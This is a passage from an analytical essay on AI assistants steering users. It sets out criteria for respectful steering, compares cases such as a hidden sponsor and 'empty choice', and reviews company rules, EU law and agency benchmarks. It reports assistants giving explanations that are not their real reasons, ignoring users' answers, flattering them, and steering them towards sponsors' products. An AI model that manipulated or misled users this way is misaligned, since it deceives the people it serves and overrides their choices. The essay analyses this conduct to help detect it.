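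The claim that we can't give the line to a very capable AI has some support, but only under certain conditions. An AI could recognise manipulation and do it anyway, so even an exact definition wouldn't be enough unless developers could also get the AI to act on it. Byrnes gives good reasons not to rely on a vague concept to restrain an AI that has a strong conflicting goal, since it would gain by interpreting every doubtful case in its own favour. A system without such a goal would have much less reason to look for doubtful cases. His pessimism also depends partly on the kind of AI he has in mind. He has promising ideas about how to install some goals in that kind of AI, but the range is limited and the goals are mostly simple and concrete. He declines to say whether his conclusions apply to language models, which learn many vague concepts from examples.

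Carroll and colleagues argue that precautions shouldn't wait for an agreed definition of manipulation. They suggest making audits easier, helping users understand how systems work, and dealing with the incentives to build manipulative systems. Stopping the tobacco company's payments, for instance, would make the smoker's assistant safer even without such a definition.

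## Criteria for respectful steering

Even without an exact definition of manipulation, testers can check particular things about an assistant, such as who pays for its recommendations and whether a user's answer changes what she gets. The arguments and experiments so far suggest six criteria for steering that respects the person:

1. *Disclosure.* The user can learn that the assistant is steering her, towards what, and for whom.
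2. *Assessable reasons.* The influence works through considerations she can assess.
3. *Dependence.* The outcome changes when her wishes change.
4. *Refusal.* Saying no is cheap, and the assistant honours it.
5. *Accepted aim.* The aim of the steering is hers, or she accepted it in advance.
6. *No hidden beneficiary.* Nobody secretly profits from what she chooses.

None of these depends on how much in control she feels, and an assistant can meet some of them while failing others.

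### What the user can find out and weigh

Disclosure rules out a hidden sponsor, where the user doesn't know who pays. It allows silent ordering, because the assistant would explain the order if the user asked. But people rarely ask about a payment they have no reason to suspect, so the assistant should volunteer anything that would surprise the user.

Disclosure isn't enough by itself. An assistant could announce that it will ignore the user's answer, and many readers kept choosing sponsored books despite the labels.

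To measure disclosure, testers can give copies of an assistant different secret instructions and have people ask it ordinary questions, such as "Why is this one first?" or "Does anyone pay you if I take it?" Because the testers wrote the instructions, they can count the false and evasive answers. They can also ask real users afterwards who gains if they choose a particular plan, and check whether the answers are correct, regardless of how free the users felt.

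An assistant can also explain a recommendation with a statement that is true but isn't why it made the recommendation. Suppose it ranks data plan B first because similar customers rarely cancel, but tells the user that B covers the data she uses. Testers could check this by raising her recorded data use above B's limit. If the assistant still ranks B first and gives the same explanation, her data use wasn't the reason for the ranking.

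Requiring an assistant to steer only with reasons the user can assess rules out guilt trips, false deadlines and pitches timed for when the user is tired. Taken literally, it would also rule out most expert advice, since few patients can assess the pharmacology behind a prescription. But they can assess whether the doctor is qualified and whether a drug company pays him, so reasons to trust or distrust the adviser have to count too. The criterion is also not enough by itself when someone selects which reasons to present. The user may be able to check every strength of one option and every weakness of another that the assistant mentions, and still not know what it left out.

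One test is to let some customers talk to the assistant and give others a plain table of all the relevant facts, including any the assistant tends to omit. Suppose 60 in every 100 choose option B after the conversation, and 35 in every 100 choose it after reading the table. The conversation moved at least 25 people in every 100 to B. That could be because it explained the facts well, so the testers should repeat the experiment with customers for whom option C is best. The conversation should move these customers towards C if it is a good explanation, and towards B if it is a sales pitch.

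### What her wishes and refusals change

Dependence rules out empty choice if "wishes" includes what the user says she wants, not just what she needs. To separate the effects of the two, testers can create accounts with identical phone records and give opposite answers on them, then create accounts with different records and give the same answer. If the choice is empty, only the difference in records will change the plan.

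They also have to check that the plan changes in the right direction, since an assistant that swapped people's requests would still make the outcome depend perfectly on those requests. They have to pick outcomes that people care about, or the assistant will get credit for letting users choose a ringtone. Even then, dependence doesn't rule out a planted wish, where the user gets exactly what she wants but learned to want it from months of jokes.

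The refusal criterion rules out contracts that customers can cancel only by post. Testers can measure how hard it is to refuse by counting the steps, minutes and money it takes, and comparing them with what it takes to accept. The count should include getting an alternative. If the user's old contract ends tonight, closing the app isn't an easy way to refuse plan B, because the user still has to find another plan. Testers can check whether the assistant honours a refusal by declining an offer from many accounts and looking again a week later. They would record whether the offer came back in different words, and whether the service got worse for the accounts that declined.

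A right to refuse does little for someone who hasn't noticed anything to refuse, as the people who sent the altered investment letter found. It also can't protect anyone the assistant has already talked out of wanting to refuse.

### Whose aim, and who gains

The accepted-aim criterion rules out planting a wish in someone. It also rules out deciding for them that they should be thriftier and steering them toward that, even with good intentions. It allows an assistant to push a runner on Tuesday if the runner asked for this on Sunday. But accepting an aim does not mean accepting every method of reaching it. For example, a smoker who asks for help quitting has not agreed to be deceived with a forged X-ray.

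Testers can first check the record for a request that came before the steering and named its aim. Someone who reads only that request should be able to predict which way the assistant will push. Detecting slow changes takes a longer experiment. A company could randomly assign customers to different versions of an assistant and have them choose from the same neutral list of plans every few months. If customers using one version increasingly choose plans with lower bills, and no more of them asked for help with saving than in the other groups, the assistant is probably the cause.

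The criterion against hidden beneficiaries overlaps with the disclosure criterion, because a payment the user knows about isn't hidden. It is listed separately because outsiders can check it without a theory of persuasion. Payments leave contracts and bank records. Testers can also move the sponsorship from B to C and see whether the recommendations shift with it, much as Salvi and colleagues did when they randomly chose which books were sponsored.

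Every commercial assistant benefits somebody. That benefit is a problem when it depends on what the user chooses, and even a flat fee depends on whether she buys anything. A ban on secret payments also would not address empty choice, which involves no such payments.

### The four cases compared

| Criterion | Open advice | Silent ordering | Hidden sponsor | Empty choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes, if she asks | No, she doesn't know who pays | No, she thinks her answer counts |
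| Assessable reasons | Yes | Only if she can compare the plans herself | No, she can't tell what the payment led the assistant to stress or omit | Nothing sways her answer |
| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Her decision counts, but the advice ignores her needs | No, her answer changes nothing |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she thinks to insist | No, she can leave but can't get C |
| Accepted aim | Yes | Yes | No, she asked for help, not a sales pitch | She wants a good plan, but never agreed to hand over the choice |
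| No hidden beneficiary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Hidden sponsor and empty choice both clearly fail on disclosure, but they otherwise fail different criteria. A regulator would miss empty choice by looking only for secret payments, and hidden sponsor by testing only whether users' answers matter. A disclosure test would catch both, though disclosure wouldn't fix either one.

Silent ordering passes with two qualifications, which matter more when the stakes are higher. They hardly matter for a phone plan that she can change next month. If she were choosing from a list of surgeons, the assistant should tell her how it ranked them without waiting for her to ask.

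### When the criteria conflict

An assistant that explained every choice of order and wording would exhaust its user. If it arranged 40 lists a week and attached a note to each, she would soon stop reading the notes, including the one that mentions a payment. It would be better for the assistant to volunteer the few facts that might change her decision and give the rest on request.

A person's refusal can conflict with a goal she has accepted, as when the runner says no on Tuesday. If the assistant can't tell whether she is lazy or injured, it should usually accept her refusal. If it stops urging her too soon, she misses one run, but an assistant that may overrule her whenever it doubts her reasons could overrule her about almost anything.

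Sometimes a user asks not to be told when her assistant is steering her. Suppose she is saving for a house and wants it to discourage spending without announcing each attempt, because announcements annoy her. She still knows that it is steering her, towards what, and for whose benefit, but not when or how. That seems acceptable if she can end the arrangement and read a log of it afterwards. But her request can't cover a bank's payment for the steering if she doesn't know about the payment. The assistant also shouldn't infer such a request from hints, because anyone with something to hide has a motive to believe that she would rather not know.

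The refusal criterion needs an exception for crises. If a user says that she has swallowed something dangerous but doesn't want an ambulance, the assistant should keep urging her to call one. It can do this openly and truthfully, so the emergency doesn't justify abandoning disclosure or inventing facts. Xu and colleagues warn that a sympathetic conversation can delay urgent help, but they also oppose refusing all such conversations or removing the warmth from them. Some isolated students have reported that a companion chatbot eased their suicidal thoughts, and people turned away by one product may move to another with fewer safeguards.

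Children may not understand a disclosure or be able to accept an aim. A parent can accept some aims for a child, such as reading more, but the child must still be able to follow the reasons. Xu and colleagues generally think that assistants should respond to a person's situation rather than her membership of a group, because no list of vulnerable groups is complete and its rules conflict when someone is old, ill and bereaved at once. But they make a partial exception for children. A chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships before she can question it, and nothing in the conversation would show this. Her age may be the only warning, so they would use it to raise the level of protection, but not to determine every reply.

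### What the companies promise

Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, describes how Claude should think and behave. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported its overhaul in January 2026. Under the new version, Claude shouldn't exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to requiring Claude to give people reasons they can assess. Anthropic also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong.

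That test resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle because an influence can pass without the user knowing about it, as long as Claude could disclose it. Silent ordering passes easily. Hidden sponsor and empty choice should fail if Claude judges its own conduct well, but a model that had learned to regard its sales talk as helpful might be comfortable disclosing it.

Anthropic also covers part of the hidden-beneficiary criterion. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. It is unclear whether this rule forbids a sponsored plan that suits the user reasonably well. On accepted aims, Anthropic asks whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it, a weaker test than whether they agreed. The constitution has much less on the practical details of refusal, such as whether Claude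 may repeat an offer that someone has turned down.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand what people intend. Human agency is now one of the Spec's five values, so models should strengthen people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) puts it.

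A model that interprets people's intentions could end up replacing their decisions with its own predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This clearly states the dependence criterion and rules out empty choice even when the assistant has predicted correctly.

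The rule on disclosure is looser. Mowshowitz reports that the model should, where possible, work what it knows about a user into its answers silently or naturally. This is sensible when the model remembers that a user is vegetarian, but less sensible when it remembers that she always picks the middle option and puts a particular option there to steer her toward it.

The new guidance on agency is also only a default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that can be changed by users and by developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI defended this arrangement in March 2026 by saying that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and doesn't want to judge morality for everyone. But a developer's freedom can harm users. The earlier, October 2025 version of OpenAI's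 *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that users may not see a developer's instructions or share its goals. OpenAI expected competition to restrain developers who imposed overly restrictive rules on their users. That works well for restrictions people notice, but it is poor protection against a hidden sponsor.

OpenAI set a firmer limit in the October 2025 version of its rules, committing not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz found this commitment unchanged in 2026. It would presumably cover a phone company that used the model to deceive thousands of customers, though much depends on what OpenAI counts as manipulation. The 2025 rules also barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. This addresses OpenAI as a possible hidden beneficiary, but not a sponsor who pays the developer.

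Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. A useful example for steering would include a sponsored plan that is also quite good.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

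- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes "significant harm" to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on this ban and the Act's others in February 2025. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and leaves people free to decide. It also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed, so a company can't avoid the ban just by showing that it didn't ask for them.

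The article covers much of the first two criteria, since it targets deception and damage to informed decisions. It does not separately require that refusal be easy, that the person accept the aim, or that nobody secretly profit. Its third condition concerns whether the technique changed her decision, while the similar-looking dependence criterion concerns whether her decision changed the outcome.

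The harm threshold excludes most everyday steering. Suppose the hidden sponsor case costs each customer €5 a month. It is hard to call that €60 a year a significant loss for one person. A million customers would together lose €60 million a year. The article does mention harm to groups, but it isn't obvious that many small losses add up to the kind of harm it requires. The ban doesn't cover the empty choice case at all, because the user gets the best plan.

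A high threshold makes sense for a ban with such large penalties, and other laws cover some of what it leaves out. EU consumer law forbids search results that conceal paid placement, and an assistant's list of phone plans might well count as search results. Article 5(1)(b) of the Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Both bans might therefore fail to protect a child whose assistant slowly taught her to want more gadgets.

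### Testing models for respect for human agency

Publishing rules for AI models doesn't guarantee that the models will follow them. OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering even though OpenAI had told its models not to flatter people.

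*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to score assistants on human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions, and tests six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages and rated their quality, and the researchers narrowed these to 500 varied ones. They sent the messages to 20 models. o3 then graded each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a fixed list. The averages below are percentages of the maximum score.

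| Behaviour tested | What scores well | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an odd value, such as a preference for palindromic numbers over money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Correcting a false claim without being asked | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the model to make it | 38.7% |
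| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 37.2% |

The six averages come to about 32%. Anthropic's models did best overall. They scored 60.7% on deferring important decisions, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's models, but did worst on avoiding value manipulation, scoring 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. When someone wanted a model to make a major decision, it typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

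These scores are a rough guide at best. When 468 people graded some of the same replies, their agreement with the average of the other graders was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3 model's agreement was higher, at 0.58, but only 0.29 for encouraging learning. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

The benchmark measures only some of what actual control requires. Asking a clarifying question is a step towards making the outcome depend on the user's wishes, but the test ends before she answers. The assistant in the "empty choice" case could therefore score well, because it asks an excellent question. None of the tests involves a sponsor or an offer that the user declines, so the benchmark could also fail to detect the problem in the "hidden sponsor" case.

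Some of the scoring penalizes behavior that preserves control as defined here. If a user has thought about it and wants someone else to decide, she has accepted that aim in advance, yet a model that decides for her loses points. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that a model knows too little after one message to make a decision as large as quitting a job. This is reasonable, but it concerns the quality of the advice. The value test has a similar problem. A model that says "That would cost you $5,000 a year, are you sure?" steers the user openly and gives a reason she can assess. The test is designed to reward going along with her odd preference, not to distinguish open objections from hidden ones, so Anthropic's low score may partly reflect frankness.

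Two tests from 2026, described earlier, come closer to measuring actual control. Mireshghallah varied only the personal details attached to identical requests and found that eight of 13 agents chose more expensive options for wealthier users. *When History Overrides Intent* gave models a user's final decision and checked whether the email they wrote carried it out. Only nine of 90 replies did. Both tests measure what the user would have ended up with, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a polite question.

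Even these tests examine models more than the products people use. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, one version of Claude scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, far above any other model, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a limit on reply length. A company's instructions are a much larger addition. To find out how a shopping assistant treats its customers, testers would have to run it with those instructions and the sponsors' payments in place.
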